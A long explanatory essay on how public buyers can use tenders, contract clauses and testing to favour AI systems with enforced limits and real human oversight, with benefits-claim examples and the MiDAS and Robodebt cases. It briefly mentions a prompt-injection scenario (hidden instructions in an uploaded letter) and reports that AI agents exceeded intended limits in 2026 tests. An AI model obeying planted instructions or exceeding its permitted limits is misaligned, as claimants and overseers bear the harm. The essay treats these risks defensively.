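# Procurement criteria as a lever for safer AI: can buyers reward bounded and human-overseen systems?

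## How public buying works and where a safety demand can enter

Procurement is the set of rules and steps by which an organisation chooses a supplier, contracts with it and supervises it. Public authorities in the EU spend around €2.6 trillion a year, or 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, put US federal purchases at nearly $700 billion. Some of this money now buys AI, and Giulia Cusenza notes in an abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) that private vendors supply most of the AI that American governments use in governing. Buyers this large can set conditions, and a number of scholars and officials want them to use those conditions to make AI safer. Buyers could favour bounded systems, in which enforced technical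 limits restrict the tasks, data, tools and actions open to the AI. They could also favour systems under human oversight, in which named people can understand, correct, override and stop the AI, and have the time and authority to do it.

Suppose a benefits office has a long backlog of housing-support claims and money for one AI system. One vendor's product reads each claim, checks it against tax and rent records and issues the decision. A rival's product does the same reading and checking, but drafts a decision for a caseworker to sign, change or discard. The first system is faster and costs less per claim. If the office wants a caseworker to review each decision, it can ask for this at several points in the buying process, and a request carries much more force at some points than at others.

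### The purchase in order

The office starts by defining its need, and the wording can determine which systems qualify before any vendor bids. "Automate claim decisions" all but rules out the drafting system, while "Help caseworkers decide claims within ten days" allows it. A safety demand is easiest to add at this point, although a statement of need doesn't bind vendors. Procurement staff may not write that statement themselves. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Your role as a procurement officer* says that officers "help define the use case" but have the most decision-making power over how bids are evaluated. The team that most wants to clear the backlog may therefore make the largest safety choice.

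US federal agencies have more instructions than most public buyers. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, tells them to convene a team with varied expertise at the start and to judge whether the system is likely to have a "high-impact" use. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, someone's access to housing or to critical government services. The deciding system plainly qualifies. The drafting system might too, if caseworkers mostly sign what it gives them.

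Next the office asks suppliers what they can offer. Section 16 of the UK's *Procurement Act 2023* lets an authority talk to suppliers before the tender to develop its requirements and design its award criteria. OMB wants demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including on the agency's own networks. The benefits office could ask each vendor to show a caseworker rejecting a bad draft and halting the system, to learn whether such controls exist and how clumsy they are. But a demonstration doesn't commit the vendor to anything, and vendors will argue for criteria that suit what they already sell.

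In the tender, the office can set mandatory requirements, and it rejects any bid that misses one, whatever the bid's other merits. The requirement "No refusal takes effect until a named caseworker has approved it" would exclude the deciding system unless its vendor added an approval step. No later stage offers a stronger tool for choosing between the two products. However, a product with a single "approve" button would pass, and so would one that shows the evidence next to the draft. An office that sets many such conditions may also get no bids. The Open Contracting Partnership advises officers to balance risk against what the market can realistically provide.

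Award criteria are the qualities that the office scores and weights to rank the bids that meet the mandatory requirements. The office can give points for how clearly a draft shows its evidence or how quickly a caseworker can stop a run of faulty decisions. Depending on the weights, a cheaper or more accurate rival can still make up those points elsewhere. The office also needs information to score the bids. Polsky and Doty describe an agency comparing bids for AI translation software when one vendor refused to share its accuracy metric, calling it proprietary. OMB tells agencies to test proposed systems before award as far as practicable, which helps. But the vendor practices it suggests as evaluation criteria concern portability, documentation, open licences and pricing, so an office that wanted to score oversight would have to write that criterion itself.

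A contract clause binds the winning supplier and gives the buyer remedies for a breach. Clauses matter more for AI than for desks, since a vendor can change the product every few weeks after signature. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor roll back to the old one if it fails. It also asks agencies to consider requiring notice before the vendor adds new AI features. The benefits office would also want traceability, meaning records that let a reviewer reconstruct what the system did, with which data and in which order. Human oversight also depends on the office itself, because a clause can require the vendor to supply a stop button but can't give a caseworker fifteen minutes per claim or a manager who doesn't punish her for using them.

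Acceptance is the check before the system goes live and, usually, before the office pays in full. The office might put wrong drafts into a batch of test claims and see whether caseworkers catch and can correct them. For independent evaluations, OMB requires agencies to use data that the agency has defined, that resemble the data in real use and that the vendor cannot see. This guards against a vendor tuning its product to the test, but it doesn't account for caseworkers paying more attention during a trial week than in the eleventh month.

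Only monitoring can detect that. The office can track how often caseworkers change a draft, how long they spend on each one and how many refusals are overturned on appeal, if it secured access to the records when it signed the contract. OMB suggests monitoring quarterly or twice a year. By the time a review finds a problem, some claimants have already lost money they were owed, and the finding is of little use unless the contract includes a duty to fix the problem.

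At renewal or exit, the office regains some of the bargaining power it had at the start. OMB advises agencies to set criteria in advance for ending the use of a system, and it applies its memo to renewal options as well as new contracts, so an old purchase can come under newer rules. Much depends on whether the office can switch vendors. If ten years of case histories are in a format that only the vendor's software reads, the vendor has little reason to take a threat to leave seriously. Without the memo's many provisions on vendor lock-in (data portability, rights to code, transparent pricing), the office would have little leverage to make a safety demand at renewal.

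### What the law lets a buyer ask for

Private firms can choose a supplier for almost any reason. A public buyer must use criteria that relate to what it is buying, tell bidders those criteria in advance, and treat all bidders equally. A criterion about how a claims system passes doubtful cases to a caseworker relates to the purchase, but one about the vendor's general safety culture or its position in public debates over AI probably doesn't. Because bidders must know the criteria in advance, an office can't start giving points for controls that stop the system when it is halfway through scoring.

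Under Article 67 of the EU's current *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), authorities award contracts to the "most economically advantageous tender", which they may identify by the best ratio of price to quality, using criteria linked to the subject matter of the contract. In the UK, section 23 of the *Procurement Act 2023* requires criteria to be clear, measurable, specific and proportionate, and the authority must describe how it will assess tenders. There is no closed list of permitted criteria. Under the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance assessing competitive tenders*, authorities may count benefits to the users of a service even where the authority gains nothing. This is useful to a benefits office, since claimants gain most from a proper review. Under the US federal idea of "best value", a contracting officer may pay more for an offer that brings greater overall benefit, judged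 on factors announced in the solicitation.

The EU rules may soon change. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the three procurement directives with a single regulation, as Jones Day's *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act* reports. McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation* estimates that adoption can take up to two years and that the text could change significantly, so the 2014 directive still applies. Under the proposal, quality would normally count for at least 30% of an award decision, and buyers could negotiate in every procedure. They could still award on price alone where specifications or contract conditions secured the quality. Criteria would still have to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, and buyers would choose which quality criteria to use. The benefits office would therefore have more room to include an oversight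 criterion but would not be required to do so.

It is mainly bidders who can enforce these rules. Clarkslegal's *Procurement Challenges under the Procurement Act 2023* (2025) lists typical grounds for challenging an award: the authority wrongly excluded a bidder, favoured one over another in scoring or misapplied its own criteria. In the US, *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) observes, the law generally reserves such challenges for "jilted commercial competitors". A vendor can therefore go to court over a vague oversight criterion, but a person whose claim the vendor's system refused cannot use procurement law to complain that the tender had no such criterion. This gives a cautious office an obvious reason to stick to price and processing time, which are easy to defend.

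### Routes that leave the buyer less control

All of this assumes that the office runs its own competition, which it often won't. *Want accountable AI in government?*, a Tech Policy Press article by researchers who studied US local governments, asks how those governments can review AI that may bypass the conventional solicitation process. In *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, sorts the federal routes by the control each leaves to the buyer.

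Federal agencies most often buy AI as a ready-made commercial product. For these purchases, Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal contracts, limits the government's ability to impose conditions beyond what is customary in the market. Negotiations start from the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy. An agency can ask for more, and the vendor can decline or charge for it. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog considers this route poorly suited to making vendors disclose training data, model weights or audit logs. The benefits office would need the logs most, because without them nobody can reconstruct how a claim was wrongly refused.

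AI can also arrive as an upgrade to existing software, as with Microsoft Copilot. The existing licence terms then apply. Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that an agency wanting different terms for the AI has to reopen the whole enterprise agreement. OMB also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI from the federal AI-buying rules, and asks agencies to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes apart from AI. A word processor that corrects spelling is exempt. If an agency starts using it mainly for its AI functions, the rules probably apply, but someone has to notice the change.

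Under a framework contract, a central body negotiates terms once and many offices then place orders. In the US, the General Services Administration does this through its Schedule, and ordering agencies have limited authority to modify the agreed terms. UK buyers can hold a mini-competition among the suppliers on a framework. Procurement Portal's *The impact of the Procurement Act 2023 on the tender/evaluation stage* interprets the rules as letting buyers develop the original award criteria at this stage, but probably not change them fundamentally. A benefits office that wants oversight scored may find that it needed to ask when the central body negotiated the framework, perhaps years earlier. Central negotiation can also help reformers, since one good clause in a framework applies to every office that orders from it.

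When an agency buys through a reseller, it signs with a company that sells licences to another firm's product and usually cannot change that product. In a sole-source purchase, there are no award criteria because the agency deals with one identified supplier and has no competing bids to rank. It can still set requirements and negotiate clauses, but it has less leverage without a rival bid.

Free trials and nominal prices can also remove competition. *Discount AI brings premium risks to public procurement*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that a $1 government deal increases "industry capture" and creates extra work for federal staff. The piece is advocacy and doesn't measure either effect, but it is easy to see how a free trial could limit competition. Caseworkers who have used a free drafting tool for a year will have built their routines around it, and the office will write its first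 real tender with that tool in mind.

"Other transaction" agreements are the hardest to place on this scale. They are US contracts for research, prototypes and some production that are not governed by the FAR, and the Defense Department used them in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Because the parties negotiate the terms, a determined buyer could secure better logs and stronger stop controls than through a commercial purchase, but a hurried buyer could end up with almost nothing. Tillipman (2026) stresses in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that even a dispute procedure exists only if the parties write one into the agreement.

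Within the FAR, Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts, gives agencies the most freedom to tailor terms on usage rights, data and transparency. Tillipman reports in Washington Technology that agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow.

### Developer, integrator and buyer

The "vendor" is often two companies. A model developer trains the underlying AI model, and a system integrator builds it into a working product and connects it, in this case, to the office's claims records. The buyer may have a contract only with the integrator. Tillipman describes the result in military purchasing, where several layers of contract divide up the rights and restrictions. The terms that a developer negotiates with the government may therefore settle only part of what military users can do with its model.

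The benefits office has to direct each demand to whoever can meet it. The integrator can keep the system away from social media data by giving the model no tool for reaching the web. But the integrator's promise of thirty days' notice before the model changes is unreliable unless the developer has made the same promise to the integrator. Lawyers call this passing of duties down the chain "flow-down". Only the office can make sure caseworkers have time to read the drafts.

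### The argument in six premises

Mulligan and Bamberger were early to argue that these details deserve political attention. Their leading example is COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. When a challenge to it reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the government's lawyer argued against review partly because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". All the evidence the two scholars found suggested that the state had left that choice to the software company. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail on its development. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that such design choices are policy, and that officials were making them through procurement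 without public participation or recorded reasons.

They wanted agencies to give up the "procurement mindset" and follow the procedures that administrative law requires for policymaking, with expert reasons and public input, instead of just improving the scoring sheet. They also called for "contestable design", meaning systems that make their built-in value choices visible and keep people involved in revising them. Buyers who put safety demands in a tender start from the same diagnosis but are more hopeful about the purchasing process.

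That hope has defenders and doubters. Polsky and Doty defend procurement as an instrument of governance for cities and states, as does the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* for armed forces, on the ground that a buyer can influence a design before anyone deploys it; Tillipman is the leading doubter, because a contract binds only its signatories and lacks the public deliberation and durability of a statute. Spelled out, the case for using procurement to favour bounded and human-overseen AI needs six things to be true:

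1. Buyers can specify the property, in words precise enough for a bidder to build to and a court to apply.
2. The property makes the system safer in actual use.
3. Buyers can give it enough weight in a tender to affect who wins.
4. Buyers can verify that the system they receive has it.
5. Vendors respond by changing their products or their terms.
6. Buyers want it, and will accept some loss of speed, performance or money to get it.

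The argument depends on some premises more than others. If vendors never respond, the benefits office can still buy the drafting system, since one is already on the market, but only its own claimants will benefit. If oversight doesn't make decisions safer, even a flawless tender only gets the office an expensive human sign-off. Advocates most easily take for granted the last premise, that buyers will want limits. In January 2026, the US Defense Secretary used the same lever to get fewer limits when he ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

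## What a buyer means by a bounded or human-overseen system

Vendors use "bounded" and "human-overseen" loosely. A vendor may call a product bounded because its terms of service forbid some uses, or human-overseen because a "Confirm?" box appears before it acts. The benefits office needs stricter definitions: a system is bounded only if its technical limits hold whatever the AI model produces, and human-overseen only if named people have the time, authority and controls to correct or stop it.

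Whether a system is bounded or human-overseen is separate from how well it does its job. Accuracy is how often it reaches the right answer on a claim. Reliability is whether it stays accurate with handwritten tenancy agreements or after a data feed changes. Security is how well it withstands people who try to make it misbehave, such as a landlord who hides instructions to the AI in an uploaded letter. Alignment is whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. A system could do well on all four even if no caseworker could stop it and it could write to every record in the office.

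The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), sample terms for public buyers, treat these qualities separately, with one article on human oversight and another on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A bidder can't answer a question about oversight with an accuracy figure. But the qualities interact. If the landlord's hidden instructions work, a system that can only write drafts will produce a bad draft, while one that can make payments may make a bad payment.

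A system can also be bounded without being overseen, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of each. (An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, for instance through a browser or a database connection.) One agent can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. The other has many tools but asks its user for feedback before continuing. In the benefits office, the first would be a deciding system that sees only the open claim and issues refusals that nobody reviews. The second would be a drafting system that has access to the whole records database but needs a caseworker to approve each step.

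### Six kinds of limit, declared or enforced

A buyer can limit the system's task, data, tools, permissions, spending and running time. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes companies' own accounts of how they set such limits.

A task limit fixes which jobs the system does. At Bank of Singapore, AI agents extract figures from a client's documents, then draft and check a memo on the source of the client's wealth. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decision about the client. A data limit fixes what the system can see. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong firm, uses a payroll agent that never receives salaries or bank details. The agent works with reference codes while separate, secure hardware handles the sensitive figures. A tool limit fixes which connections a model can act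 through. For example, a model without an email tool can't send email. A buyer should read the tool list closely, because a single entry can undo the other limits. IMDA points out that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them.

Permissions determine what the system may do with each tool. The benefits system might be able to read rent records but not change them, and IMDA advises that an agent's permissions should not exceed those of the person who authorises it. A spending limit caps the money at stake. Before each payroll run, Terminal 3's human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer. A limit on running time or attempts stops a system that would otherwise keep trying. At Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires, the software ends the run if an answer hasn't passed its quality checks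 within three rounds. The benefits office could cap the total value of payments the system changes in a day, and cut off its access to a claimant's records when the caseworker closes the claim.

A vendor can declare any of these limits without enforcing it. Suppose the system may read only the records of the claimant whose case is open. The vendor can write this rule into the terms of service, which may give the office a legal claim later but leaves everyone's records within the system's reach. It can put the rule in the prompt, the instructions that the AI model receives with its task, but the model may not follow it. To enforce the rule, the vendor can give the system a database account that returns only that claimant's records. IMDA prefers controls of this kind, especially for higher-risk actions, because attackers can bypass instructions in a prompt and models can "forget" them. It makes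 an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a second model that screens the output may work better. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their developers' intended limits during tests, so a vendor's claim that a limit exists is not evidence that the system enforces it.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor can't keep a product out of the AI Act's high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. The guidelines are not binding, and they concern legal classification. Describing the product's limits consistently across all its documents would count in a vendor's favor, but a buyer couldn't infer from this that the software enforces those limits.

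Published documents won't settle the matter for most products. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents. They found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation, which confines an agent's actions to a sealed environment, for nine of them. They didn't test the products, so some of the other 21 may have isolation that isn't publicly documented, and the office would have to ask the developers about it.

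### Before, during or after the action

A caseworker can approve an action before it happens, supervise the system as it runs and intervene if needed, or review its actions afterwards. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, uses approval and review for different jobs. Its agent handles about 60% of the company's IT tickets, password resets and similar requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

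Dayos sorted the tickets by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. By the same test, the benefits office could let the system sort incoming documents and have staff check a sample later, since a clerk can easily refile a payslip. But the office should require a person's approval before the system stops a rent payment, because the claimant may be in arrears before any reviewer opens the file.

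Supervision during the run demands a lot from both the product and the staff. Someone has to be watching, and the system has to act slowly enough for that person to react. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for overseers to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. The overseer also needs a way to pause or stop the system. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to do this for 20 of the 30 agents they examined, and no documented stop option for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which a caseworker with 3,000 open claims will hesitate to do over one odd letter.

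### The abilities that Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act includes a legal list of what overseers need. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, among them those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

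- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

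The last two are functions a tester can try out. The others depend partly on what a caseworker is thinking, and a provider can only help with that. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system). Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A provider could therefore meet part of its duty by telling the office, in a manual, to train its staff.

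Buyers need to work out what "safe state" means for each purchase. A halted benefits system should presumably leave existing payments running, since freezing them would do the harm the stop button is meant to prevent. Article 14 also doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop, or how many decisions one person may oversee in a day. It is more exact about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. For these systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in some policing and border uses.

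Buyers who want these abilities soon will need to require them by contract. The legal duties for listed high-risk uses, which include benefits decisions, now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. The vendor of the drafting system can't avoid those duties because a caseworker signs off, since under the draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

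### A scale of autonomy

Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's "level of autonomy", but does not define any levels. Engineers have tried to define them for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed, each named after the role left to the user.

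| Level | User's role | What it might look like in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The caseworker works through the claim and asks the AI for a summary or a calculation. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The caseworker and the AI divide the work, and the caseworker can edit or take over the AI's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI leads and asks for the caseworker's judgement along the way. The caseworker can request changes but may not be able to take over. |
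| 4 | Approver | The AI does the work and turns to the caseworker only for a sign-off or when it gets stuck. |
| 5 | Observer | The AI decides the claim. The caseworker can read the log and use an emergency off-switch. |

The drafting system has features of two levels. It prepares the whole decision alone, as at level 4, but the caseworker can rewrite the draft, as at level 2. The scale is still useful in a tender, because a buyer can exclude the deciding system just by specifying "no higher than level 4". Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting.

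A procurement office that used Feng and colleagues' scale would need to name it, because other scales use the same words differently. The user is the "consultant" at level 3 of their scale, while on one of the scales in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of definitions and metrics, the AI is the consultant at level 2. Feng and colleagues' "user" can also be another AI agent, so approvals for a level-4 product might come from software rather than a person.

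The level can also change within one product. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" in the same product anywhere from 3 to 5. They also report that actions in HubSpot's agent builder require approval by default, but agents that start on an automatic trigger can run without it. The office should therefore specify the level for the configuration it will use and ban switching to a higher level.

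### Five requirements the office can test

If the tender asks for "appropriate human oversight", every bidder will promise it. The European Commission's model clauses repeat the five abilities from Article 14, which helps a little, and include an optional annex for specific oversight measures. The annex is blank for the buyer to fill in. The benefits office might write:

1. No refusal, reduction or stopped payment takes effect until a named officer has opened the claim and recorded a decision on it. The payment system rejects any instruction that lacks one.
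2. While working on a claim, the AI can read only that claimant's tax and rent records, can write only to the draft, and has no other tools. Its access ends when the officer closes the claim, or after 30 minutes of running.
3. Any officer can halt work on a single claim, and a duty manager can halt the whole system, within 60 seconds. Existing payments continue and no further letters go out.
4. For any claim, the office can retrieve within one working day the records that the AI read, its draft, the software version, the officer's changes and the time the officer spent.
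5. No new version, tool, data source or permission goes live until the office has approved it in writing. Until then, the approved version keeps running.

The numbers are illustrative, and a real office would set them based on its own caseload. Unlike "appropriate", each requirement is specific enough for an outsider to test, for example by timing the stop or asking the system for a neighbour's file. Feng and colleagues propose an evaluation that starts by running the agent with no user involvement. This would suit the first requirement, because any refusal that went through during that run would show that the approval step was not enforced.

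Some of this depends on the office's own systems. The payment software that rejects unsigned instructions may come from a different supplier, and only the office can name the officers. The office should also decide what happens when no officer is available. IMDA recommends denying the action by default. Here, that would mean the office issues no new refusals and existing payments continue.

### Hard cases

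The model inside the drafting system can probably also write poetry and computer code. The system is still bounded if the application around the model enforces the limits, because the model can't use a browser that the application never connects. Limits on tools do much less to control what the model writes. It can still produce a fluent but mistaken paragraph on why a claim should fail, and the caseworker has to catch it.

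An office that buys a general chatbot and uses it to process claims is in a weaker position because it has no narrow application to rely on. It may also take on a provider's legal obligations. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, this can happen when an organisation changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

If an officer presses "approve" 400 times in a working day of seven and a half hours, each claim gets a little over a minute, without breaks. The system meets the wording of the first requirement, because a named officer opens each file and records a decision. It doesn't meet the definition of human oversight, which includes enough time to review each claim. At fifteen minutes a claim, one officer could decide 30 a day, so the office would need 14 officers to decide 400.

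IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes and how quickly they respond, since low rates and short times may be signs of rubber-stamping. A low override rate could also mean that the drafts are very good. Response times are more informative, because nobody can check a tenancy agreement against tax records in eight seconds. The fourth requirement gives the office those times, but the office has to be willing to hire people when they are too short.

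Vendor updates raise a different problem. Say the spring release lets the drafting system search the web and message claimants. Under Feng and colleagues' certificate scheme, a new tool could invalidate the agent's certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. The model clauses require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but a change counts as one only if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The supplier carries out that assessment itself. A vendor that had planned the web search all along could argue that nothing substantial has changed. That argument would not matter under the fifth requirement, because every new tool needs the office's approval, whether or not anyone considers it substantial.

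The drug company MSD goes further and, by default, confines each AI agent built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own product. This is less convenient because an agent in one program can't act in another, but it limits the damage an unexpected feature could do.

Finally, imagine that the deciding system gets 99% of claims right, handles only housing support, and can't be interrupted. It is accurate and bounded, but nobody oversees it. On most days this would harm few claimants. But if the tax authority changed a file format and the system read monthly incomes as weekly ones, staff would see the wrong refusals going out and be unable to stop them. Products with this weakness exist. Staufer and colleagues report that users of Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, can't easily intervene after sending a request until the agent has finished.

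Feng and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention could sometimes make results worse, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow. If experiments showed this for housing claims, the office would have a reason to drop the caseworker's review of each decision. It would still want the stop control in case of a misread file, because a manager can see that 2,000 refusals in one morning is wrong even if they can't judge individual claims better than the system.

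## Whether oversight and limits make a system safer

From late 2013, Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and to accuse people of fraud without a caseworker's signature. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it checked. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars.

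The 93% covers only the reviewed cases in which the computer had made the determination, the Associated Press (2017) reported. In a set of about 28,000 cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed about 47.5% of those it reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), but people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. Even the lowest of these error rates is far too high for a system that accuses people of fraud.

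Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with a simpler calculation. It compared welfare records with tax data to find overpayments. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax data gave only a yearly total, so the system spread that total evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. Recipients then had to prove that they didn't owe the money, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

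Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government withdrew or refunded debts and agreed to a A$112 million settlement fund, BTW Media reports.

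These cases are good evidence that an unreviewed system can harm many people before anyone stops it. They are weaker evidence that a reviewer would have prevented the harm, because neither government ran a reviewed version for comparison. In Michigan, a reviewer with the right documents probably would have helped. Some records were lost or corrupted in the move to MiDAS, and by the spring of 2014 claimants were showing judges documents that disproved the fraud findings, according to Government Technology. A caseworker who phoned the claimant could have seen the same documents, but one who looked only at the MiDAS screen would have had little reason to doubt the fraud finding.

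Robodebt is a harder case for advocates of oversight. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* notes that Australia had used algorithms to find overpayments before, but not without human oversight. Yet an officer under orders to apply income averaging would have approved the same unlawful debts. Tribunals could set aside individual debts, and they rejected averaging in numerous decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using the method and the scheme ran until 2019.

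### Green's objection to the human reviewer

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

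Green's first premise is that people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended for release. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green expects these failures because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

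Green next turns to the idea that requiring human oversight makes a doubtful system acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is pointless unless it can change sentences, and if it can, it has to be good enough to do so. The court trusted the judge and so avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

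Finally, Green argues that oversight shifts blame down to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. In the benefits office, a manager who expects 400 approvals a day could blame a wrong refusal on the caseworker who signed it. This part of the argument holds even if reviewers are good at their job, because managers and vendors could still blame them for the system's mistakes.

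The first premise is the weakest, at least as a general rule. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. A later survey of experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used domain experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the result and could earn more by clicking faster. Caseworkers have more reason to care about the result, although those with quotas also have some incentive to rush.

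Green's remedy allows for such differences. He would presume that oversight doesn't work until the agency proposing it shows otherwise. The agency would test how people make decisions with the algorithm, first laypeople and then practitioners, and adopt it only if decisions improve. It would publish its reasons, win approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring afterwards. The Robodebt commission also recommended a check above the individual caseworker, in the form of a body with power to monitor automated decision-making, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

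Buyers shouldn't automatically give credit to a bid for including a human reviewer. The office needs evidence of how well that reviewer works with the proposed system on the kind of claim involved.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

The largest body of evidence predates today's models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as in the drafting system.

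On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, whereas adding a person to a better-performing AI made the results worse by 0.54.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81% and the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, which weakens the case for vendors offering those features as oversight.

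The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose the AI gets a share *a* of claims right. The caseworker corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. Review improves accuracy only if

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*.

A hypothetical caseworker reviews an AI's draft decisions on 1,000 claims, correcting 40% of the mistakes and spoiling 4% of the correct drafts. If the AI is 80% accurate, she fixes 80 claims and spoils 32, a net gain of 48. If it is 95% accurate, she fixes 20 and spoils 38, a net loss of 18. She is just as good at her job in the second case, but she has fewer mistakes to find and more correct drafts to spoil.

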